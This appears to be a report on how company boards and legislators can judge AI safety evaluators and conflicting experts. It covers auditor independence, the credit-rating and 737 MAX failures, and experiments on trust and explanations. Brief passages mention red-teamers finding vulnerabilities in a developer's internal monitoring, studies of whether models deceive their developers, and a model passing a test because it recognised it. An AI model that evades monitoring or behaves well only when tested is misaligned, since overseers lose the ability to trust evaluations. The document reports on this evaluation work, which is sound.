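Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI's 2025 terms offered every assessor payment that did not depend on the result, and some declined it. Such terms remove the direct financial incentive to report a favourable result, but an assessor that depends on a developer's fees may still worry about whether it will be invited back. Anthropic says evaluators need independence, among other things, and thinks they should hold no equity in the company they examine.

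Assessors can also raise money elsewhere. METR reported in August 2026 that it had obtained commitments of about $71 million in six months. Outside funding protects an assessor from losing its income over one harsh report, but the developer can still withdraw the assessor's access.

#### Has it worked?

Outsiders have found problems that the companies had missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found several. No customer could have run these tests, and a director trained in statistics could not have discovered the weaknesses from a system card.

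METR has also disagreed with a company that gave it access. It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company had promised to take more care. A legislator who asked only whether the risk was low would miss this disagreement.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR's staff from auditing Anthropic. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who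 work inside banks, but banks have no power to remove those supervisors.

METR's published disagreements are some evidence that friendship has not kept it from speaking up, but it still has no power over whether a model is used. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, it could tell Anthropic and, subject to redactions, the public, but someone else would have to stop the model.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. If she is right, an auditor's approval of a vague claim would add little,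 and the comparison with accounting fails for now, because accountants agree fairly well on what a profit is and there is no similar agreement about what these claims mean.

### When the checkers fail

Other industries have already tried relying on checkers, and two of their failures are well documented.

#### Credit ratings before 2008

Pension funds and banks bought securities backed by American mortgages without examining the loans, because rating agencies had graded them. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that one agency, Moody's, had given its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. In 2006 Moody's gave that grade to about 30 of these securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

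The commission blamed flawed computer models, pressure from the financial firms that paid for the ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few resources and a lack of meaningful public oversight. Anyone could have learned who paid for the ratings. A fund manager who knew about this conflict of interest had a reason to be wary of all the ratings, but she could not use it to work out which ones were wrong.

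To notice the danger, she would have had to ask what assumptions about house prices lay behind the ratings. Moody's gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall, which would damage thousands of apparently separate securities at once. She could have asked, without rebuilding the model, what would happen to her triple-A holdings if prices fell by a fifth everywhere. A second agency's agreement could have given her little comfort if both had made the same assumption. Asking these questions took some skill in judging evidence as well as sources, and perhaps the confidence to put an awkward question to an institution that everyone else trusted.

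#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some certification work on its behalf. Those employees know the aircraft best, and the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. Airlines, passengers and foreign regulators relied on the resulting certifications. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor.

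The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results of its investigation in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure in their work.

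Boeing had also given MCAS more power over the aircraft during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found in 2019 that the FAA had received information about the system in fragments, through groups that were not in close contact, so it was hard for anyone there to see the combined effect of the changes. This failure would count as an abstraction error in Brundage and colleagues' sense.

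Passengers could not have noticed anything. Airlines and their pilots had little chance, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and they would first have had to learn that the software existed. Foreign regulators could have asked which parts of the certification the FAA had checked itself and which it had left to Boeing. The FAA needed to know what had changed since it last looked at MCAS, and what the software would do if one sensor failed. Its engineers could have understood the answers, but they lacked the information, which was held by employees of Boeing, the company seeking approval.

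The two failures call for different remedies. Investors might have avoided the mortgage securities if they had known more, but passengers with more knowledge would still have boarded the plane. When the checker lacks the evidence, educating the people who rely on it does little good. The checker needs the right to see internal records and talk to staff without the company's permission, which is why the restrictions on whom Apollo's team can talk to deserve attention.

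### What the law requires

Most of the checking described here is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The US government also tests models under agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in such agreements. According to Claims Journal (2026), the government centre that runs the tests had no basis in statute at that time, though some lawmakers had introduced bills to make it more permanent.

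In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models, though a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

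The European Union goes further in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act behind the code is binding.

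These rules also cover different harms. In a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the California law and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. They leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI, which the European code partly covers. A company could truthfully advertise that an auditor had found it compliant with California's law, but a school buying a chatbot for teenagers would learn nothing from this about the risk it probably cares about most.

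### How to read an assessor's report

Even with good auditors, a decision maker needs to understand their reports. This takes much less knowledge than testing a model, but more than checking that a report exists.

A buyer reading an independent report has to start with its scope. Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests work. A favourable report would mean that the tests are good at catching deception, but the models could still have failed them. METR's study of OpenAI's largest training run will cover only that run. If a vendor cites either report, the buyer should check that it covers the model in the vendor's product.

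To judge an assessor's independence, a decision maker should ask about payment and access, as she would with any reviewer, and also find out who approved the assessor's staff and what it could do if it was unhappy. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Foundation's safety committee. That is better than having nobody to complain to, but everyone who would hear the complaint belongs to OpenAI or to the foundation connected with it.

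Exclusions are the easiest part of a report to miss, because they often appear in a note on method or a paragraph about redactions. A good report states what the company withheld and whether it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR could not say the same of its October assessment at Anthropic. A legislator who compares what the two reports say about redactions can see that she has more of the evidence in one case than in the other, even if she can't follow the experiments in either.

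The directors considering the customer-service agent may find that no assessor has examined a question close to theirs. The embedded teams are studying whether advanced models deceive their developers or speed up AI research, and none is checking whether a shop's agent gives refunds to the wrong people. The board could pay for its own review, but it would then have to decide what the reviewer should examine.

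## Can non-experts tell the better expert?

A board that pays for its own review has to choose the reviewer, and a board that reads other people's reviews has to decide whom to believe when they conflict. Goldman's criteria, such as credentials and track records, help only if people look for the right signs and interpret them correctly. Levy doubts that novices can do so in the disputes where they most need to. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on parts of this problem, but on topics such as economics, abortion, dark matter and school mathematics rather than AI safety, and mostly with students or members of the public.

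### Trusting whoever agrees with you

In *‘Identify the Expert’* (2023), Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues tested 600 people representative of England and Wales in age and sex. Each participant answered ten two-option economics questions and saw the answers of two computerised advisers. One adviser, the Expert, gave the answers that academic economists agree on and got all ten right. The other, the Populist, gave the answers most popular among 120 laypeople in a pilot study and got four right. Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They then picked one to answer the questions for them, and earned £3.15 for picking the Expert or £1.05 for picking the Populist.

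Only 32.5% of the first group of 200 picked the Expert, fewer than the 50% expected by chance. Leaving out ties, about 85% picked the adviser who had agreed with them more often.

That rule works only for people who already know the subject. An adviser who is always right agrees with you as often as you are right, while an adviser who repeats popular opinion agrees with you as often as you share that opinion. Agreement is therefore evidence that an adviser is the Expert only if you give the right answer more often than the popular one. Participants in the first group gave the right answer on an average of 5.2 questions out of ten and, judging by their results, the popular answer on about 6.9, so most of them should have picked the adviser who agreed with them less often.

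Alysandratos and colleagues told a second group of 200 people how many questions they had each answered correctly, which is usually enough to identify the Expert by counting agreements. Someone who got five right must agree with the Expert on exactly five. If she agrees with one adviser on five questions and with the other on seven, the first is the Expert. Even so, only 42% picked the Expert. A third group saw the same information about a stranger's answers, so their pride was not at stake, and 34% succeeded. Counting could not help when both advisers had agreed with the person equally often, but excluding those cases raised the success rates to only 45.6% and 38.4%.

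Overconfidence explains part of the failure. On one question, participants were more than 80% confident on average, but fewer than 30% were right. Alysandratos and colleagues calculated whom a perfectly logical person would have picked, given each participant's stated confidence. In the first group, that person would have found the Expert in only 57 of 200 cases, so better logic would not have helped people who were sure of wrong answers. Participants who had answered at least eight questions correctly, and so least needed an expert, found the Expert 80% to 100% of the time.

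The experiment tests what people do when they have only two opinions and their own to go on. Participants had no credentials, track records or arguments to consider, so it does not test most of Goldman's list. A director who thinks chatbots are harmless may well use the same rule and judge the favourable reviewer of a customer-service agent to be more expert.

### Which signs people use

People judge experts better when they know something about them. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026), 208 Americans first rated how relevant different attributes were for deciding whether someone is an expert. They rated a related degree, years of education, personal experience and moral character as relevant, and gave little importance to the person's politics.

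Another 498 people then read short biographies of invented experts on six topics, including nutrition and abortion. A relevant degree raised trust by 0.53 standard deviations and long research experience by 0.54, which are medium-sized effects. Recognition from other scientists raised it by 0.41. Weaker evidence of knowledge had much smaller effects, with 0.11 for a degree from a famous university and 0.09 for a large social-media following. For advice on stocks, however, being a self-made multimillionaire raised trust as much as a degree in finance did.

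In the third study, 1,776 people read a biography of a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The biography listed either a medical degree and long experience or a mechanical engineering degree and little experience. Some participants also learned whether the researcher was for or against abortion rights. Qualifications still raised trust, but sharing the researcher's view on abortion rights had more than twice the effect (0.195 versus 0.075 on a scale based on how much of the variation in trust each factor explains).

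| Researcher | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Less qualified, shares the participant's view | 5.05 |
| Highly qualified, view unknown | 4.92 |
| Highly qualified, holds the opposite view | 4.01 |
| Less qualified, view unknown | 3.98 |

Participants on both sides of the debate were about equally biased. They also rated a researcher's academic background as more relevant when the researcher agreed with them, even though the biography listed the degree. This is a problem for any board that asks its members why they trust a reviewer, because a director may sincerely cite the reviewer's credentials when the reviewer's opinion is what persuaded her.

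Güngör and colleagues chose abortion because most people already have views on it, and they suggest that expertise might outweigh politics on less contested subjects. Experiments on real scientific disputes support this suggestion. Johnson (2019), in *Experiments in Lay Cues to the Relative Validity of Positions*, told members of a US online panel about disagreements over dark matter, marijuana and sea-level rise, and varied what they learned about each side. The quality of a side's information, majority support, experience and where the scientists got their degrees were among the strongest influences on which side participants judged more likely to be right. Similarity of values was among the weakest.

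A larger experiment with 3,150 Americans, *How people decide who is correct when groups of scientists disagree* (Johnson, Mayorga and Dieckmann, 2023), gave similar results, and replication was also among the strongest influences. The signs mattered most for dark matter, in which few people have a stake, and least for marijuana.

These studies measure what persuades people, not whether they choose the better expert. Participants learned that one side had better information without having to work it out from a technical report. A director reading three reviews of an AI agent isn't told which reviewer is better informed.

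People also tend to overlook whether the experts in a majority formed their opinions independently. Yousif et al. (2019) found that people were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports relied on one original source as when they drew on several independent ones. They did so even right after saying that independent sources were more believable. Directors who make the same mistake would treat three approvals based on one test as three separate findings.

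Scientific references can mislead people too. O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) ran four experiments, each with 382 to 605 Americans, on false claims about an invented virus and genetically modified food. People who trusted science were more likely to believe the claims when they came with scientific references. Reminding participants to evaluate claims critically reduced their belief, but reminding them of the value of trusting science did not. Decision makers who trust science could likewise give a vendor's white paper too much credence because it has many footnotes.

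### Advice and confidence

Identifying the better expert helps decision makers little if they then ignore her advice. In a 1997 experiment, the psychologists Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found that people typically moved their own estimates only about 20% to 30% of the way towards an adviser's. Later researchers have often found the same tendency, which they call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's.

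In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020), about 200 Americans rated statements such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off", learned what either economists or the public thought, and rated them again. On a five-point scale, ratings of the China statement moved 0.17 points towards the economists' view among participants who saw that view, and 0.11 points towards the public's view among those who saw that one. The difference could easily be chance. Most participants said they trusted economists on economic policy, but they did not move further towards the economists' view than other participants did. The study could have missed a modest preference for experts because its sample was small.

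The researchers then asked people, before they heard anyone's opinion, to explain step by step how the matter worked. Afterwards, people moved more towards the economists' opinion than towards the public's. Even explaining an unrelated topic had this effect, presumably because people noticed how little they could explain. This is a point in favour of Barrett and colleagues' proposal to make directors write down what they understand before a vote. Writing this down might make them better at deferring even if it taught them nothing about AI.

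People who do defer often defer to whoever sounds confident. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun tested this in a 2013 paper, *Cheap talk and credibility*. Confident advisers lost credibility when participants saw that the advisers had been wrong. But when that feedback was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying data on confident advisers' past performance, so they were less likely to find out when that confidence was unjustified.

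A board buying an AI agent is usually in the position of the participants without feedback. If a reviewer says flatly that the agent is safe and is wrong, the board may not find out for months, if ever. Meanwhile, a reviewer who gives a range and lists what she could not test sounds less competent. Directors could partly correct for this by asking every reviewer for the same estimate, such as the expected number of failures per thousand conversations, and by asking the confident reviewers for their track records first.

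### Listening to experts who contradict each other

Courts and legislatures often deal with expert disagreement by hearing both sides. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, tested whether that helps. Participants had 60 seconds to answer each two-option problem from a US college-entrance mathematics test. They gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before answering, they heard from two advisers, also participants, who had seen the solution. One adviser earned money when listeners got the problem right, and the other when they got it wrong. Listeners knew this but didn't know which adviser was which, and both advisers could lie.

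Boudreau and McCubbins then changed the rules so that in some rounds advisers paid a penalty for lying, in others the experimenters might correct false statements before anyone heard them, and in others the advisers could exchange reasons. The table gives average earnings per problem in cents. These are estimates from a statistical model, so one of them exceeds the real maximum of 50.

| Condition | Less skilled listeners | More skilled listeners | Easy problems | Hard problems |
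|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisers | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposed advisers | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| The same, with a $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| The same, with a $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| The same, with a 50% chance of correction | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| The same, with a free exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| The same, with reasons that cost $1 each | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

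Hearing two opposed advisers did not help the less skilled listeners. A $1 penalty quadrupled these listeners' earnings, even though a dishonest adviser could make up to $5.50 by fooling everyone.

Exchanging reasons also raised listeners' earnings, but only on easy problems. On hard ones, listeners earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 without. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments were too hard to follow or turned into accusations of lying. Their conclusion that exchanging reasons closed the gap between less and more skilled listeners is less convincing. When reasons cost $1, the gap was 11 cents, almost the same as the 12 cents without reasons. The 11-cent gap was not statistically significant because the estimate was less precise.

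The earnings on hard problems with a 50% chance of correction are probably too noisy to show whether a partial check makes people too trusting. The loss on those problems might mean that it does. But adding a $1 fine for advisers caught lying raised earnings to 43 cents, while a $2 fine raised them only to 14 cents, and a bigger fine should help at least as much as a smaller one.

The hard problems are the ones relevant to a board. A half-hour debate between the vendor's scientist and a critic may help a board judge whether the tests included refunds, but is much less likely to help it judge whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test. A financial penalty looks more promising. For example, the contract could make a reviewer repay her fee if she misstated what she had examined. But the advisers in the experiment knew the right answer, so they could be wrong only on purpose.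 A penalty does little to prevent honest mistakes, and many experts on every side of AI safety are honestly mistaken.

### Would directors do better?

Directors are generally better educated than the public, used to taking advice and answerable for the result, but this may help them less than one would expect. Even the less skilled half of Boudreau and McCubbins's listeners included people who had scored better than 87% of test-takers nationally. In the fiscal policy study described earlier, legislators learned from expert research about as well as the public did.

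In a 2016 experiment, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues gave problems in interpreting statutes to 253 sitting judges, as well as to lawyers and members of the public. The public's values affected their answers. The judges' values did not, even though the judges were as divided as the public along cultural lines on matters such as climate change and marijuana. Lawyers also resisted the bias. The researchers concluded that professional training protects people's judgement, but only on questions within their profession.

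If that holds for company directors, a former finance chief would be good at noticing when a reviewer of the accounts was leaning towards the answer management wanted. She might not have that advantage with a reviewer of an AI system, but she could still apply what she knows about fees, incentives and suspiciously tidy reports, since those look much the same in any industry.

Some features of AI safety disputes make choosing an expert harder than in these experiments. Specialists often have no agreed answer, and a model may be off the market before anyone learns who was right about it. Many directors use chatbots every day, which could give them the false sense of understanding that Meyers and colleagues had to undo. Arguments about AI also increasingly follow political lines. According to *Politics interferes with the ability to assess expertise* (2018), a report on research by Joseph Marks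 and colleagues, learning an adviser's political views made people worse at judging and using that adviser's expertise, even on subjects unrelated to politics. A legislator choosing between two witnesses on AI regulation will usually know which party each one advises.

*Do Populists Listen to Expertise* reports on survey experiments with more than 7,500 people in five countries. People with populist views were less willing to accept expert advice, but stronger arguments moved them about as much as they moved everyone else.

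Other features make the directors' job easier. They have weeks, whereas Boudreau and McCubbins's listeners had 60 seconds, and they can question the experts or have staff check a claim. Whether a customer-service agent gives away refunds also has little to do with political identity. Most importantly, directors can sometimes create a track record when none exists. Suppose one reviewer predicts two wrong refunds in 1,000 conversations and another predicts ten. The company runs a supervised trial of 1,000 conversations and finds nine. That result is more than 600 times as likely under the second reviewer's rate as under the first's, so the directors learn whom to believe on this point without understanding either reviewer's method.

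A trial like this could show which of two experts makes careful forecasts about smaller things, but it cannot show which is right about a rare catastrophe. The more careful forecaster may also know nothing about the subject of the catastrophe, for instance if the trial covers refunds and the catastrophe involves bioweapons.

### An experiment with directors

Researchers could use old cases to test directly whether non-experts can tell the better expert. They would collect pairs of expert opinions on AI systems where later evidence showed which expert was closer to the truth, such as failures in real use that one of them had predicted. They would remove company and model names, then ask serving directors to choose which expert to rely on and then to approve, refuse or restrict the system.

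Each director would first record her own view, so that the researchers could see how often directors chose the expert who agreed with them. The researchers would assign directors at random to three groups. The first would read only the two opinions. The second would also see details of the experts' funding, access and past forecasts, and the third would get all of this and could question the experts. The researchers would also test machine-learning engineers, to see how much technical knowledge adds, and members of the public, to see whether the earlier findings carry over.

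In some of the cases, the less accurate expert should have better credentials and a more confident manner. Otherwise, directors could score well by trusting the more prestigious expert, and the experiment would not test Levy's worry that novices cannot tell real experts from sophisticated imitators.

If directors who read only the opinions were right half the time, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 65%. Recruiting that many serving directors would be hard but possible, perhaps through the institutes that train them. If the group given background facts improved that much, the result would support judging the source of an opinion. If only the group that could question the experts improved, boards would have a reason to insist on meeting their reviewers. If the engineers did well while every group of directors stayed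 near 50%, it would be hard to defend letting people without technical knowledge choose the expert.

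## Does more explanation bring trust into line with reliability?

A board that has chosen its expert will usually ask for an explanation to help it judge how far to rely on the expert's verdict that a product is safe, and most vendors are glad to give one. Many studies have found that people who get explanations tend to follow advice more often, but seldom become much better at noticing when it is wrong. Most of these studies gave people advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation.

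### Right on average, wrong case by case

Trust calibration is the match between how far people rely on a source or system and how reliable it is. Lee and See reviewed research on people's trust in machines such as autopilots and factory controllers in *Trust in automation* (2004). They distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because an operator can trust a controller and still have no time to switch it on. People misuse a machine when they trust it to do more than it can. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. People also leave good machines unused because they trust them too little, as some paper-mill operators did.

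In research on AI advice, overreliance means accepting wrong advice and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the skill that would prevent both, which is telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Averages can hide a lack of this skill. Suppose an AI assistant correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about a vendor's documents, and four directors use it in different ways.

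| Director | Correct answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can tell which answers are wrong | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Accepts four answers in five, at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Distrusts the assistant | 40 | 2 | 42 | 58 |

The first two directors each accept 80 answers, which matches the assistant's accuracy, so they look perfectly calibrated to anyone who only counts how often they accept its answers. But the first makes no mistakes, while the second makes 32 and would make fewer by accepting everything.

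Lee and See also ask how specific a person's trust is. A director with specific trust might rely on the customer-service agent to give out opening hours but not to approve refunds, and would reconsider after the vendor changed the model.

### What explanations do to reliance

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people each judged the prices of 16 used cars with advice from an AI system that was correct for 75% of the cars. One group saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, a written explanation, or both.

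| What people saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The last group followed the system on 74% of cars, which almost exactly matched the system's accuracy, yet it accepted about 65% of the system's wrong advice. This group made the most correct decisions because it agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Anyone who always followed the system would have been correct on about 75% of the cars.

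Displaying the separate verdicts made a difference only when they agreed. On those cars, it cut the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%. But agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be correct. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, and both came from the same underlying model. A board faces the same problem when several approvals rest on one test.

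The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme from 2017 to 2021 to build AI systems whose explanations would help people understand them and trust them appropriately. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles to estimate how explanations affect people's accuracy. AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations over no help. Compared with the same kind of advice without explanations, the gain was only 0.09, which means that the average person with an explanation would outscore about 54% of those without one. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in the most careful studies, where it could have been due to chance.

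Explanations may be more useful to people who find out afterwards whether the advice was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. When people got explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they got both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the margin of error includes zero. Only ten of the studies gave feedback in any condition, and none assigned it at random, so something else may explain the difference. The pattern is still plausible, because feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. A supervised trial could provide this feedback on refunds, but not on rare catastrophes.

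Some explanations help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI partner, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. Explanations made people better at spotting deceptive writing, where the explanations contained information people lacked. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, where people could already see most of what mattered. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (not) to know*, experts made predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI system. Those who had seen an explanation of the system's logic had a better sense of their own ability. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no benefit from explanations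 written to persuade.

A board should therefore prefer explanations that it can check. A director who is told "The agent refused this refund because the purchase was 45 days old and the limit is 30" can look up the age of the purchase and the limit, but "The agent weighs the full context of each request" gives her no facts to look up.

### Confidence scores and words such as "unlikely"

A developer could also report how sure it is, or have the AI system do so. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites research in which stated uncertainty improved trust calibration and reduced overreliance. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted confident recommendations more often than unconfident ones but did not make better decisions, because the cases that were hard for the AI system were also hard for them. A low confidence score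 therefore helps a director only if she has a better source to consult.

The form of the warning also matters. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people hard medical questions with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. People saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or uncertain words shaded red. The shading made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately kept the model's own estimates, which are often too confident when the answer is wrong, so the result is better evidence about the displays people get today than about what accurate scores could do.

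Most assurances that reach a board express uncertainty in words. In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, later recalled telling a State Department official, who had assumed much lower odds, that he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

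Defining probability phrases only partly prevents readers from misunderstanding them. The UN's climate panel defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%, but a 2014 study in 24 countries by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the number beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Even then, "below 10%" includes both one chance in 20 and one in a million, a difference that matters enormously when the risk is a bioweapon. When METR concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, a legislator could have taken "low" to mean either. She should ask for a number or a range, the period it covers, and how much of the estimate rests on judgement.

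Hedging can also discourage people from taking good advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises an experiment in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept AI answers, but no more accurate.

### The feeling of understanding

Explanations can also make people think they understand more than they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how each one worked. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. People can see a device's parts and know what it does, and they mistake this for knowing how it works.

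Suppose a vendor's diagram has arrows running from "user request" through "safety layer" to "response". A director who sees it may feel that she understands the safety layer when she has learned only that the diagram has a box with that name. Asking her to explain what the layer does, as Barrett and colleagues propose, would show that she doesn't understand it.

Technical detail can make a bad explanation more appealing, even when the detail is true. For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Half the explanations also mentioned brain areas in a way that added nothing to the logic. Laypeople could tell good explanations from bad ones, but found the bad ones much more satisfying when they mentioned the brain.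 Students in an introductory neuroscience course did too, but neuroscience experts did not. Later experiments by Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found a similar effect in other sciences when explanations included irrelevant references to smaller parts or more basic processes.

Those experiments did not test AI safety claims, but a similar explanation is easy to write for one. For example, "The agent made no unauthorised refunds because its safety-tuned attention layers prevented unauthorised refunds" is circular, but mentioning attention layers makes it sound less circular. A director can check for this by deleting the technical phrase and seeing whether any reason is left.

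Length may have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of how AI affects people's judgement of their own knowledge, describes a study in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues cite work in which explanations with no useful content raised trust. A 186-page safety report may contain excellent evidence, but its length is evidence only of effort, and weaker evidence of that now that AI tools make long text easy to produce.

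### Does AI literacy help?

Knowledge can help people rely on AI more sensibly, but it matters what they know. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students who knew more about programming relied more appropriately on an AI assistant for programming problems (a correlation of 0.37). In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where people judged teaching situations, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time when the AI's suggestion was incorrect, compared with 76% for members of the public. Both studies concern knowledge of the task rather than knowledge of AI. A former retail manager on the board may spot a bad refund decision faster than a software engineer would.

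Knowledge of AI itself has a more mixed record, and people who have more of it can be more confident without being more accurate. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test. Participants scored about three points above a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. This correlation does not show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident, but it is a reason not to let the board's keenest AI user speak for everyone.

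People can also trust AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overrated their own ability rejected AI advice they should have taken. An overconfident director could therefore trust a system too much if she overrates it, or too little if she overrates herself.

Short courses have produced modest results so far. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people played the part of a language model going through training. Afterwards, they rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 in a control group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, possibly because both had heard about AI's limitations. A drop in trust is an improvement only if it occurs mainly where the system is unreliable, which a general trust score doesn't measure.

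In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students managed their use of a language model better during a science task after a workshop on AI literacy. Their self-rated AI literacy predicted neither how they used the model nor how well they did. A company therefore learns little of use by surveying its directors on whether they feel "AI-ready".

Knowing that AI makes mistakes may not be enough either. Software engineering students interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) knew that AI could give them incorrect information but relied on it anyway, and some said deadlines left them little room to work differently. Directors who receive 400 pages on Friday for a vote on Monday face similar pressure, and teaching them about AI errors won't give them more time.

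### Trust in the system and trust in the people behind it

Most of these experiments tested trust in an AI system that gives advice one case at a time. Their results apply directly to the staff who will supervise the customer-service agent, and to a director who asks a chatbot about her board papers. They apply only loosely to the vote on buying the agent, because the directors are relying on what the vendor and the reviewers tell them about the agent, not on its advice.

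Trusting a vendor is different from trusting its agent, because an honest vendor may sell an unreliable agent and a vendor that hides failures may sell a good one. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. A director can learn something about a reviewer in the same way, but still has to find out which version of the agent the reviewer examined.

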